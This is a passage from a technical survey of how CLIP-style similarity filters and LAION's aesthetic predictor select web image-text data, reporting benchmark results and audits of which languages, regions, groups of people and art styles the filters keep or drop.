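instead of $\log r$. Compare a good pair with $r=100$ and a bad one with $r=0.01$. After training on clean data, their log-ratios differ by 9.2. If 10% of the training pairs are random the difference is 6.7, and if half are random it is 4.6. At CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, these correspond to gaps in cosine of 0.092, 0.067 and 0.046. The good pair still ranks higher in every case, but the encoder's ordinary errors can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one. This would produce a steady decline, however, and doesn't account for so sudden a collapse.

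The collapse also seems to conflict with the theory of Pareek and colleagues, in which a filter trained on the unfiltered data works well. Their result requires $n$ to be large compared with $1/\eta^2$, so perhaps 10 million pairs were too few. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that, within a single training run, later and more accurate versions of a model also filtered better. The two findings are compatible if accuracy predicts filtering quality reasonably well only among filters trained on the same kind of data.

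Fang and colleagues built their best filter by further training OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on a private collection of 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had checked. They then fine-tuned it on the training images of ImageNet and of two sets of captioned photographs, MS COCO and Flickr30k. They used this filter to score the 12.8 billion pairs and kept the top 15% as a dataset called DFN-2B. A model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points above one trained on DataComp-1B, but its average over 38 tasks was only 0.6 points higher, at 66.9.

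The 38 tasks include test images from all three datasets used to fine-tune the filter. At the second-largest scale, the fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% and the overall average from 55.0 to 56.0. It also helped on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, which suggests that the filter did more than select copies of the test images. But much of the improvement came from fine-tuning the filter on the same datasets used for testing.

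### Newer filters

*Filter Like You Test*, by Shechter and Carmon, explicitly selects training data to prepare for the test. It replaces the similarity score with a scoring model that learns which pairs are useful. The scoring model weights each batch of web pairs, and a CLIP model takes one training step on the weighted batch. The method then measures how well the updated CLIP model classifies a batch of ImageNet training images and adjusts the scoring model to give more weight to the pairs that helped.

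On its own, this did worse than the filter of Fang and colleagues, reaching 31.6% ImageNet accuracy with the 128-million pool, compared with 36.7% for theirs. Accuracy rose to 35.9% when Shechter and Carmon used the same training method to find weights for a sum of 12 scores. The two ordinary CLIP scores in the sum got weights of only 0.08 and 0.21, while a public reproduction of the fine-tuned filter got 0.80. Repeating the highest-scoring pairs up to 56 times in training raised accuracy to 40.1%.

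A stronger limit on repetition brought in more varied pairs. It lowered ImageNet accuracy to 39.5% and raised the average from 37.5 to 37.8. These differences are small, but a plain threshold produced the same trade-off. Keeping the top 10% gave better results on ImageNet than keeping the top 20%, but worse results on average. Limited resources restricted the tests to the two smaller scales, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would remain with billions of pairs.

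Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, replace the contrastive encoder with a small vision-language model called UniFilter. To train it, they had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet write captions at four levels of quality for 40,000 web images. The worst captions were unrelated to the image, the next had serious errors, the third had a single wrong detail, and the best were accurate and complete. UniFilter learned to grade them from 0 to 3. The captions with a single wrong detail train it to detect errors that contrastive encoders make, such as matching an object with the wrong colour.

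Speed used to be a strong reason to prefer CLIP for filtering billions of images, but UniFilter processed 130 image-text pairs per second on the same hardware, compared with 128 for the CLIP filter.

When Wang and colleagues compared UniFilter with the Fang filter, the ranking depended on the kind of model trained on the selected data and on the test. Vision-language models trained on UniFilter's selection averaged 31.3% over five sets of questions about images, compared with 28.7% for the Fang filter's selection. Both filters kept 30% of the pool in this test, which may have put the Fang filter at a disadvantage because Fang and colleagues had tuned it to keep 15%. Wang and colleagues then trained CLIP models in the DataComp contest, with the Fang filter back at 15%. There the Fang filter was clearly ahead on ImageNet, by 34.4% to 31.1% for UniFilter's best setting. The two nearly tied on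 the average of 38 tasks, at 34.5 and 34.3, and UniFilter led on retrieval by 27.9 to 25.9. A union of the two selections had the highest average, 35.0.

DataComp distributes web addresses rather than images, and some of the links are now dead. By June 2024, Wang and colleagues could download only 99.6 million of the 128 million images, while Shechter and Carmon obtained 119 million. Both teams re-ran the main competing filters on the images they had, so comparisons within each paper are fair, but accuracies from different papers aren't exactly comparable.

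Nicolicioiu and colleagues used no outside filter. Their model first trains on the whole pool. It then scores all the pairs, and the 30% with the highest scores count double in the next round of training. The model repeats this for eight rounds, with new scores each time. A pair that scores low in one round stays in the pool, so the model can learn from it later and score it higher.

A new model trained on the final mixture reached 9.9% on ImageNet, compared with 9.0% for the plain pool. A mixture that gave double weight to the pairs chosen by OpenAI's much larger CLIP reached 9.8%. Both mixtures beat the hard cut, which reached 7.3% in this long training. The gains are modest, and the experiments are small by the standards of web datasets. But the results suggest that some of the harm from a similarity filter comes from deleting the low-scoring pairs, and that a developer could avoid that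 harm by showing those pairs less often.

### Filters for image generators

All 38 DataComp tasks test how well a model recognizes or matches images, not whether an image generator trained on the data would produce good ones. A generator may need pairs that don't help with ImageNet, and it can learn faults, such as adding watermarks, from pairs that don't harm an encoder. Developers who use a similarity filter to choose data for a generator are therefore using a method that its inventors tuned for a different purpose. Even for their own purpose, Fang and colleagues acknowledge, "We still do not know exactly how to optimize directly for dataset quality", and they describe the match between image and text as a weak stand-in for that quality.

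Developers still use this method. For Qwen-Image, an image generator released in 2025, Alibaba used filters based on Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2 to remove images whose text didn't match. Using two encoders may catch errors that one would miss, but both are contrastive and probably share many weaknesses. The Intern Lumina U2 team instead used a vision-language model as a judge. This avoids a fixed cosine threshold, but someone still has to decide which grades are good enough.

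MOSS-Image, another generator, scored 0.52 for rendering text without extra filtering and 0.12 with it. The filtering kept 43% of the records. This comparison covers all the extra filtering together, so it can't show that a similarity threshold caused the drop. An ordinary similarity filter tends to favour images with writing in them, so it probably wouldn't cause the drop on its own. A filter that masks or mirrors the writing before scoring would be a more likely cause, since Yu and colleagues had to add images of digits back after using one.

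## Whose images and texts the similarity filter removes

DataComp's standard similarity filter keeps 30% of the raw pool, including about half of the pairs with English text but only about a fifth of the rest. Among pictures that show a single face, it keeps those of men slightly more often than those of women. These findings come from *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit by Rachel Hong, William Agnew, Tadayoshi Kohno and Jamie Morgenstern.

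Hong and colleagues applied this filter, with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the encoder, to the smallest DataComp pool. The filter kept 3.84 million of the 12.8 million pairs, a pass rate of 30%. They also calculated the pass rate for each group of pairs.

The pool has no record of who appears in an image or who wrote a text, so the team searched the texts for words that name a group, ran software on the faces, detected the language of the texts and looked up where the websites were based. All the groups in the audit are "imputed", meaning that a program guessed them.

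### Language and region

A language detector marked 35.5% of a random sample of 100,000 texts as English. Of these English pairs, 48% passed the filter, the highest rate of any language. If 30% of the whole sample passed, then about 20% of the pairs in other languages passed, and the filter raised the English share from 35.5% to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest rates. In general, the rarer a language was in the raw pool, the less often its pairs passed.

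OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so its preference for English is unsurprising. Hong and colleagues expect the multilingual part of LAION-5B to lean towards Western languages for the same reason. That inference is less certain, because LAION scored the non-English texts with a multilingual version of CLIP.

To compare regions, the team grouped the whole pool by web address ending, such as a country code. The endings with the highest pass rates belonged mostly to Western countries, and those with the lowest mostly to non-Western ones. The team found a similar pattern when it looked up the server locations for a million pairs, although a site's server may be in a different country from its owner. Among English texts alone, the regional gap shrank and some non-Western countries had high pass rates, but many others still had low ones.

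### Words about people, and the sites that gain

Texts with the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the similarity filter much less often than texts with other identity words. Researchers had earlier found the same pattern in a large text dataset, where a list of banned words caused it. The similarity filter has no such list, and nobody trained CLIP to detect offensive language.

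These rates are low compared with those for other identity words, some of which are very high. Texts that mention a woman or women pass 61% of the time, twice the average, so a text can pass much less often than others on the list without falling below 30%. Low rates can also arise without hostility in the training data. A photograph can show a woman but seldom shows that someone is bisexual, so even an accurate caption may match the picture poorly. The filter removes low-scoring captions from the dataset whatever the reason for their scores.

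Stock-photo and shopping sites make up most of the 20 common websites whose image-text pairs pass the filter most often. When Hong and colleagues sorted a random set of websites by category, stock photos passed 20 percentage points more often than the next-highest category. Pinterest and WordPress supply many images but are not among the sites with high pass rates. Stock-photo companies have a commercial reason to describe exactly what each picture shows, since customers find pictures by searching.

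Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, also has a high pass rate. Worksheets usually have their titles printed on them, and CLIP gives high scores to images containing text that repeats the caption. Popular American and British news sites, including *The New York Times*, also do better than average, although the much broader category of news and media sites does worse. Much of this material is under copyright, so the filter increases the share of work that its owners intended to sell. Some of the stock photographs in the pool were unwatermarked thumbnails.

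### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for cases in which groups that are already scarce in the raw pool also have lower pass rates. The filter then widens a gap that already existed on the web. For two groups, the arithmetic is

$$\frac{\text{men after}}{\text{women after}}=\frac{\text{men before}}{\text{women before}}\times\frac{\text{pass rate for men}}{\text{pass rate for women}}$$

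To count men and women, the team first ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, on 100,000 images. It found exactly one face in each of about 11,000 images. The team labelled these faces a second time by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those in the Chicago Face Database, a set of photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. The team gave each face the gender of the seven most similar reference photographs and counted it only if all seven agreed. This left 5,514 faces.

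| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Men per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 2,444 | 3,070 | 126 |
| After the filter | 608 | 847 | 139 |
| Pass rate | 24.9% | 27.6% | |

The pass rates differ by 2.7 percentage points. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.249\times0.751}{2444}+\frac{0.276\times0.724}{3070}}\approx0.012$$

or 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.0 points. A gap of zero lies just outside it. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula treats the images as independent and many pictures from one website have captions in the same style.

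Rekognition's own labels are stronger evidence of a gap. They cover all 11,000 or so faces, and the pass rate for men is 3.8 points higher. The same calculation puts this gap between roughly 2.1 and 5.5 points. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before the filter and by 63.9% after it. The two results show that the gap doesn't depend on one labelling method, but they aren't independent confirmation because the faces overlap.

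Whether images of males or females pass the filter more often depends on age. Among children and teenagers, the pool has more images of girls than of boys, and images of girls pass more often. Above age 20, the pool has more images of men, which also pass more often than images of women, and the difference is substantial for people in their sixties. In both age ranges, filtering increases the share of the more common group, as exclusion amplification predicts.

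Race does not follow the pattern of larger groups passing more often. White people make up 66.8% of the labelled faces, but they passed less often than faces labelled Latino or Black, and only faces labelled Asian had a lower pass rate. Black men had a pass rate of 35% and Black women 29%, both above the overall rates for women and men in the table.

The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels. On 160 reference photographs set aside for testing, the method got the gender right every time. It got the race right 90.6% of the time overall, but only 65.0% of the time for Latino women. The photographs were also easy to label because everyone in the database wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera in the same light, so the method probably makes more mistakes on web images.

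If the order is real, the way people write captions could explain it. They may mention race more often when the person in the picture is not White, and captions that name something visible tend to score higher. Nobody has tested this explanation on the pool. Texts that mention well-paid or prestigious jobs passed slightly less often than texts about other jobs, which is further evidence against a simple ranking by social advantage.

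### What could cause the gaps

A pass rate is the share of a group's image-text pairs that the filter kept, so it doesn't show whether CLIP would score the same picture differently if the person in it belonged to another group. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave that comparison to later work.

CLIP's poor handling of languages other than English explains only part of the regional gap, because the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear among English texts. Language could also account for some of the gender gap. English pairs pass the filter about 28 percentage points more often than others, so if pictures of men came with English text 10 percentage points more often than pictures of women, that alone would produce a gap of about 2.8 points. The audit can't exclude this because its sample was too small to analyse images and texts together, as the extended version of *Who's in and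 who's out?* explains.

Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text. Even an unbiased filter would then produce gaps between groups, and those gaps should shrink in comparisons of pairs from the same site or pairs with equally accurate captions. The success of stock-photo sites at passing the filter suggests that caption style matters a great deal. Hong and colleagues accept that alt-text could explain some of their results but consider it infeasible to check across the pool. They argue that the gaps matter whatever their cause, since developers train widely used models on the filtered data.

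Random mistakes in the gender and race labels would usually shrink a measured gap rather than create one. If 5% of the gender labels were wrong in each direction, a true gap of 3.0 points would look like 2.7. Mistakes that depend on the score are a bigger concern because they can create a gap, and here the same family of models supplied both the scores and some of the labels. As a check on gender, Rekognition's labels matched the CLIP-based ones on 95.4% of the 5,514 faces, and when the team inspected the 254 disagreements, the CLIP-based label was more often right. The race labels come from CLIP embeddings alone and have no such check.

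**Associations in CLIP.** CLIP may also associate groups of people with particular words. If so, captions containing the same word would pass the filter more often when they mention one group than another, even if they are equally accurate. Hong and colleagues tested this roughly by comparing each common word's pass rate in texts that mention women and in texts that mention men. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often in texts that mention women, and "technology", "career" and "person" in texts that mention men.

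These are the widest gaps from a long list of words, and a word needed only 100 texts to be included. A pass rate based on 100 texts can easily be off by 10 points, so some of the words are probably there by chance. "Texas" and "comfortable" also had higher pass rates with men. The comparison doesn't control for caption accuracy either.

The audit cannot separate the last explanation from the others because it has no pictures that differ only in the apparent group of the person shown, each scored against the same caption.

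Each cause needs a different remedy. A multilingual encoder would help with language but not with poor captions, and better captions would not remove an association between a group and a word.

### Racial associations in CLIP and its open copies

Tests without a filter show that such associations exist. Hong and colleagues report Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP associates images of White people more strongly with being American. In a test in OpenAI's original CLIP paper, the model sorted photographs of faces into categories that included animals and criminals. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, by Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, reports that photographs of people whom the test set labelled Black had about a 14% chance of being placed in one of those categories.

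Birhane and colleagues repeated the test on 14 open copies of CLIP, using the 597 portraits in the Chicago Face Database. Each model matched each portrait to one of eight descriptions: a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. Some of the models were trained on LAION-400M and others on the two billion English pairs of LAION-5B, so the researchers could compare models of the same design trained on different datasets.

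Growing the dataset had opposite effects on how often large and small models labelled portraits of Black and Latino men "criminal". With the larger ViT-L design, the share rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. With a smaller design, the shares fell by 20 and 47 points. Labels for non-human animals became less likely with more data.

The design of the test partly explains the size of these changes. Only one of the eight descriptions is harmless, and web pages rarely caption a portrait "a human being". A plain photograph of an unsmiling face also looks like a police photograph. One of the smaller models, trained on LAION-400M, labelled even 63% of the White men as criminals. Small differences in cosine also become large differences in probability, as they do in CLIP's training. But these features apply to every portrait, so they can't explain why the same model labelled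 more of the Black men, 89%, as criminals.

A filter with such an association could keep a portrait of a Black man when it is paired with a text about crime and drop the same portrait when it is paired with a neutral text. How often this happens is unknown. The experiment also does not show that filtering caused the associations in the open models, because both LAION datasets had passed a CLIP filter and Birhane and colleagues had no model trained on the unfiltered pairs for comparison.

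### What a filter does to the trained model

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared filtered and unfiltered data in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, removing only harmful images and personal information, and from these they made three datasets of 5 billion English pairs each. They chose the first at random, the second with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as a similarity filter, and the third with a different model that they had trained on web data to recognise mismatched pairs. They then trained a SigLIP model on each dataset.

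The table gives average error rates (%) for the random dataset and the CLIP-filtered one. The Western tests include ImageNet and searches in two collections of captioned photographs. The cultural tests use photographs of household objects and landmarks from many countries.

| Pairs seen in training | Western tests, random | Western tests, CLIP filter | Cultural tests, random | Cultural tests, CLIP filter |
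|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 31.5 | 28.1 | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| 5 billion | 25.9 | 23.8 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| 10 billion | 24.6 | 22.8 | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| 20 billion | 24.6 | 22.0 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| 30 billion | 23.2 | 22.1 | 49.5 | 55.0 |

As training went on, the filter's advantage on Western tests shrank from 3.4 points to 1.1, and its disadvantage on cultural tests grew from 0.8 to 5.5. Wang and colleagues write that the bias remains at 100 billion examples, but this comparison stops at 30 billion. Those 30 billion are six passes through the same 5 billion pairs, so the comparison doesn't test whether a much larger filtered dataset would make up the loss on cultural tests.

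All three datasets are in English, so the loss must come from which English pairs the filter kept, not from the removal of other languages. The other filter did even worse on the cultural tests, with an error rate of 61.8%, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's CLIP.

Most of the loss comes from three of the six cultural tests, in which a simple classifier, trained on ten examples per place, uses the image embedding to predict where a photograph was taken. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 63 countries, the error rate for this task was 72.5% with the random data and 82.8% with the filtered data. When the task was to name the object instead, the error rate rose only from 49.4% to 51.4%. Filtering seems to reduce what a model learns about the differences between countries much more than it reduces the model's ability to recognise a stove or a bed.

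With the filter, the error rate in object recognition rose more for photographs from the richest households in Dollar Street (from 34.3% to 37.8%) than for those from the poorest (from 67.0% to 67.9%). In another collection, it rose by 0.8 points for Europe and 0.6 points for Africa. Differences this small may be noise, since the results come without margins of error, but they give no sign that the filter widened the gaps between rich and poor households or between Europe and Africa.

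In one test, a model trained on CLIP-filtered data was less skewed by gender than one trained on random data. Wang and colleagues tested whether each model matched ImageNet pictures better with "male" or "female", regardless of what the pictures showed. After the longest training, the results were 31 points away from an even split with the random data and 14 points away with the filtered data. The DataComp audit, by contrast, found that a similar filter removes a larger share of the images of women than of the images of men. The pools differ, and the test doesn't measure how often women appear, but the result is a reason not to predict a model's biases from pass rates.

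### Keeping more of the world in the data

Many developers go further than a similarity filter and deliberately keep only English text. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured what models lose from this choice. They trained SigLIP models on English pairs, on pairs in all languages, and on the same global pairs with the texts machine-translated into English. Translation let them measure the value of the images separately from the difficulty of learning many languages. They trained three models for each dataset, and each model processed 10 billion pairs.

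Training on translated global data instead of English-only data raised accuracy on landmarks from 43.8% to 49.5% but lowered it on ImageNet from 70.4% to 68.2%. An English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. On household objects, global data narrowed the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes from 32.5 to 27.4 points. The largest difference was again in telling countries apart, where accuracy on one test rose from 23.2% to 36.5%.

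Developers can train on global data without taking the full loss on ImageNet. With five parts English data to one part translated global data, Pouget and colleagues got 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as with English alone, and 46.4% on landmarks. Training on global data first and then briefly on English data at the end had a similar effect. The team also repeated the main comparison after using a similarity filter trained on global data to remove about 60% of the pairs. Global data kept its advantage on the cultural tests, but both sides had been filtered, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss caused by the filter itself.

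Another option is to show the model rare languages more often. In the 100-billion-pair collection, Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8% of the data. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1%, which for Telugu meant showing its pairs about 28 times as often. The average error rate in matching images and captions in these languages fell from 75.0% to 70.1%. Average error rose by 0.3 points for other languages and by 0.7 points on Western tests. On the cultural tests, it fell by 0.7 points with the full collection but rose slightly when the team used samples of 1 or 10 billion pairs.

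Upsampling can only repeat pairs that are still in the dataset. If a similarity filter has already removed most of the Telugu pairs, there are fewer different images to repeat, so the order of the two steps matters.

These experiments all used contrastive encoders rather than image generators, so they can't show how the filter changes the people and places that a generator draws. A generator might be more sensitive to missing images than an encoder, because it has to produce a kitchen in Lagos rather than recognise one. Or it might draw better kitchens from fewer, well-captioned examples. To test this, researchers would need to train two generators with the same training budget, one on the filtered pairs and one on a random sample of equal size from the same pool, and count what each draws for the same prompts.

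## Scoring images for beauty

A similarity filter keeps a dull photograph of a kettle as readily as a striking one if both are captioned "kettle". Developers who want attractive pictures therefore add an aesthetic predictor, which estimates how highly people would rate an image's looks. The best known is LAION's, which helped select the training images for Stable Diffusion. LAION's founder, Schuhmann (2022), presented it in *LAION-Aesthetics*. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor's scores and reconstructed how Schuhmann had made it.

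### From an image to a score

The predictor works in three steps:

1. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 turns the image into an embedding $x$ of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1.
2. A linear head turns the embedding into a score, $s=w\cdot x+b$.
3. The developer keeps the image if the score reaches a chosen cut.

The calculation doesn't use a caption or prompt, so an image of a mountain lake gets the same score whether the user asked the generator for a mountain lake or a bowl of soup.

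Schuhmann fitted the weights to ratings from people who had said how much they liked each image, from 1 to 10. Taylor and colleagues describe the head as a stack of linear layers. With no nonlinear step between them, two such layers amount to one:

$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)\,x+(W_2b_1+b_2)$$

The predictor is therefore a single direction $w$ in CLIP's embedding space. If an edit shifts an image's embedding by $d$, the score changes by $w\cdot d$, whatever the picture shows. If blur lowers the score of a passport photograph, it will lower the score of an Impressionist garden just as much, unless CLIP encodes blur differently in the two pictures. Heads with nonlinear steps can learn effects that depend on the picture, and the ones Schuhmann tried predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose the linear head because he preferred its ranking of LAION's images.

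A few months earlier, RiversHaveWings (2021), a programmer posting under that name, had already fitted a linear regression from CLIP embeddings to photograph ratings and used the resulting direction to make generated images look better. This was an early case of using the score as a target for a generator.

### From scores to Stable Diffusion

Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion LAION images with English captions and published subsets with different minimum scores. About 1.2 billion images, half the total, scored at least 4.5. Raising the minimum to 5 left 600 million, and raising it to 6 left 12 million, which is 98% fewer. A minimum of 6.5 left 625,000, or one image in 3,800 of the original set.

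These numbers apply only to version 2 of the predictor. With version 1, which Schuhmann trained on just 5,000 ratings, LAION offered 120 million images that scored above 7, and 8 million that scored above 8.

Stable Diffusion's developers began using the cut of 5 with the model's second version. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, they trained the first version for 237,000 steps on LAION's English pairs and then for 194,000 steps on high-resolution images, with no aesthetic cut in either stage. They continued from there to make the second version, training for 515,000 steps on images that scored above 5, were large enough and probably had no watermark. Researchers use the tiny 6.5 subset to fine-tune generators and test new training methods, and some report the share of a generator's images that score above 6.5 as a measure of quality.

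### Who the raters were

Three sets of ratings trained version 2. The counts come from Taylor and colleagues.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| What the images are | Photographs from online contests | AI-generated pictures | Logos from the web |
| Who rated them | Users of dpchallenge.com | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

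Schuhmann's figure of 176,000 for SAC is probably the number of ratings, since the dataset has 146,372 images with an average of 1.2 ratings each. This does not explain his figure of 15,000 for LAION-Logos.

The AVA ratings date from 2002 to 2012 and come from an English-language site where photographers competed on set themes. The SAC ratings come from volunteers who made pictures with a chat bot in 2022, and the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of them. SAC's documentation assumes that most raters lived in the United States and Europe, and warns that their taste would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". AVA supplies more than 99% of the ratings, but training uses one average per image, so a generated image rated by one volunteer counts as much as a photograph rated by 210 photographers.

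Pooling the sets also mixes two kinds of judgment. SAC and LAION-Logos record how much someone liked a picture, while AVA records how well a photograph scored against others on the same theme. The AVA paper found that themes such as fear drew lower scores overall, so a head trained on the raw averages can learn to give frightening pictures low scores even when they are well made. The paper objected to scores stripped of their context, and the dataset keeps every image's full spread of votes. Averaging discards that spread, which showed that the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional.

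Much of this history was hard to find. Taylor and colleagues found LAION-Logos only through an unlisted video that Schuhmann had posted in LAION's chat group. In the video, he says he included each dataset once because the results suited his taste, and that he could no longer find some of the code. He asked for volunteers to improve the predictor, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

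Schuhmann chose by eye between heads with similar errors, but their weights came from other people's ratings, so Taylor and colleagues go too far in concluding that the predictor follows the taste of one man. The audit did not include retraining the head with different raters, so the link from these raters to the scores below remains an inference, though a reasonable one.

### What scores above 6.5

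For the audit, Taylor and colleagues used the 1.2 billion web images that score at least 4.5, 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 pictures from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. They examined which images in each set score above 6.5.

**Web captions.** For each word that names a group of people, they calculated

$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\ s\ge 6.5)}{p(\text{word})\;p(s\ge 6.5)}$$

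which is positive if the word turns up among the top images more often than chance would predict. (It is the same log-ratio that an ideal contrastive encoder learns for images and texts.) "Woman" and "women" had the highest value and appeared in 15,706 of the 625,000 top captions. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians also gained, while words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims lost. Some of the counts are tiny: 20 captions with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender" and 2 with "bisexual".

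Images whose captions mention Asian or African people did better than those whose captions say "Caucasian" or "European". This need not mean that the predictor scores White people lower. Captions rarely name whiteness, as Taylor and colleagues point out, so searches for those two words miss most pictures of White people. Searching for "white" brings in unrelated images, such as white dresses and white walls.

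The result for women needs similar care, because a caption word is a weak guide to who is in the picture. In the DataComp audit of the similarity filter, texts that mentioned women passed twice as often as the average text, yet pictures of women's faces passed slightly less often than pictures of men's. The 6.5 subset is also only about a thousandth the size of the one that trained Stable Diffusion, so the result applies mainly to models that developers fine-tune on the small set.

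Stock-photo agencies, shops and web hosts are the main sources of the larger set. Among images scoring above 6.5, more come from sites such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px, where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work.

**The Metropolitan Museum.** Only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5. The table shows 11 of its 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | 6 or higher | 6.5 or higher |
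|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
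| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

None of the African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian works reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", a habit of judging art by White, Western taste. They add that the predictor's tendency to give flat pictures higher scores may explain part of the result.

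The way museums photograph objects may explain most of the gap between departments. A museum usually photographs a bowl or a statue alone against a plain background, and such pictures score low wherever the object was made. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest median. Only one of the 37,709 European objects reached 6.5. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one such image from the Egyptian department, the Islamic department, and the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas combined, so it is unsurprising that they had none.

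The difference between paintings and objects can't fully explain the bias, however. The 177 top images include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs, and according to the audit, all are by Western or Japanese artists. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of them. The museum also has many Chinese scrolls and Persian miniatures, which are as flat as a Hokusai print, but none is on the list. Comparing only flat works would measure this bias properly.

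The medians also show that more than half of the images in European Paintings, Photographs, Drawings and Prints, and one mixed private collection pass the cutoff of 5 that Stable Diffusion's developers used. Fewer than half pass in each of the other 15 departments.

WikiArt consists mostly of Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, which removes much of the difference in culture and medium, but scores still varied greatly by subject and style. Among cityscapes, 11.7% scored at least 6.5, compared with 4.9% of portraits, 3.8% of landscapes, 0.6% of illustrations and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The rates were 5.9% for Realism, 5.3% for Romanticism, 4.9% for Impressionism, 0.5% for Cubism and 0.1% for Pop Art.

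Two painters of Paris streets, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, inflate the figure for cityscapes. Of their 384 pictures, 376 scored at least 6.5. If WikiArt classes nearly all of their pictures as cityscapes, about 3.9% of other painters' cityscapes scored that high, the same rate as for landscapes. One of Picasso's 762 pictures scored at least 6.5, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did.

The predictor seems to favor recognizable places and people, painted or photographed in a conventional way. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it mainly measures photorealism, but that doesn't quite fit, since Impressionist pictures have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones and Hokusai's prints look nothing like photographs. The audit also links the caption result for women to the "male gaze", the art critics' term for pictures of women made to please a male viewer. WikiArt's nudes are evidence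 against this, since only 3 of 1,923 reached 6.5 and 6% reached 6, compared with 40% of portraits.

### The case for the filter, and whose average it is

On average, people prefer the images such filters select. The predictor's head is fitted to average ratings, and much of the raw web consists of blurred snapshots and product shots that few people would want a generator to imitate. *Fine-T2I* fine-tuned an older generator, LlamaGen, on its filtered dataset and had volunteers compare the generator's pictures from before and after on 500 prompts. The fine-tuned version won 80.7% of the comparisons for visual quality. The aesthetic predictor accounts for only part of this result, because the dataset also relied on much stronger generators and a strict check by a vision-language model.

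But an average rating depends on who the raters are. Suppose one group would rate a picture 7 and another would rate it 4. If the first group makes up a share $p$ of the raters, the average is $4+3p$, and the picture passes a cutoff of 6 only if $p$ is at least two thirds. The raters for LAION's predictor were contest photographers and AI enthusiasts, and there is no record of how other people would have rated the same pictures.

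Taste in generated images also changes. Fine-T2I reports that people a few years ago often rated highly stylized images as better, and now prefer natural, photograph-like ones. It shows examples in which the images with higher aesthetic scores look less natural than those with lower scores, and it does not treat any such score as the truth. It still used an aesthetic score to filter about 422,000 pictures from three sites where photographers share their work, on the grounds that people had already exercised judgment there. It discarded 60% of the pictures, apparently mostly because they scored below 6.5.

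### What developers use in 2026

Developers still use LAION's predictor. *HiDream-O1-Image* cites it as the model that removes unattractive images from its training data, and NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier*, part of a toolkit for preparing datasets, is a packaged copy of the predictor's second version. Other developers have moved to newer scorers, many of which still depend on a contrastive encoder.

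| Developer or dataset | Aesthetic scorer | Contrastive encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | LAION's predictor | Yes, CLIP |
| NVIDIA | LAION's predictor, version 2 | Yes, CLIP |
| Fine-T2I | Aesthetic Predictor V2.5 | Yes, SigLIP |
| WaiT for the Signal | Written prompts, no ratings | Yes, SigLIP 2 or MetaCLIP |
| JoyAI-Image, pretraining | Unnamed aesthetic score | Not disclosed |
| JoyAI-Image, later stages | ArtiMuse, a vision-language rater | Not as the scorer |
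| WeLM-Image | In-house preference model | Not disclosed |

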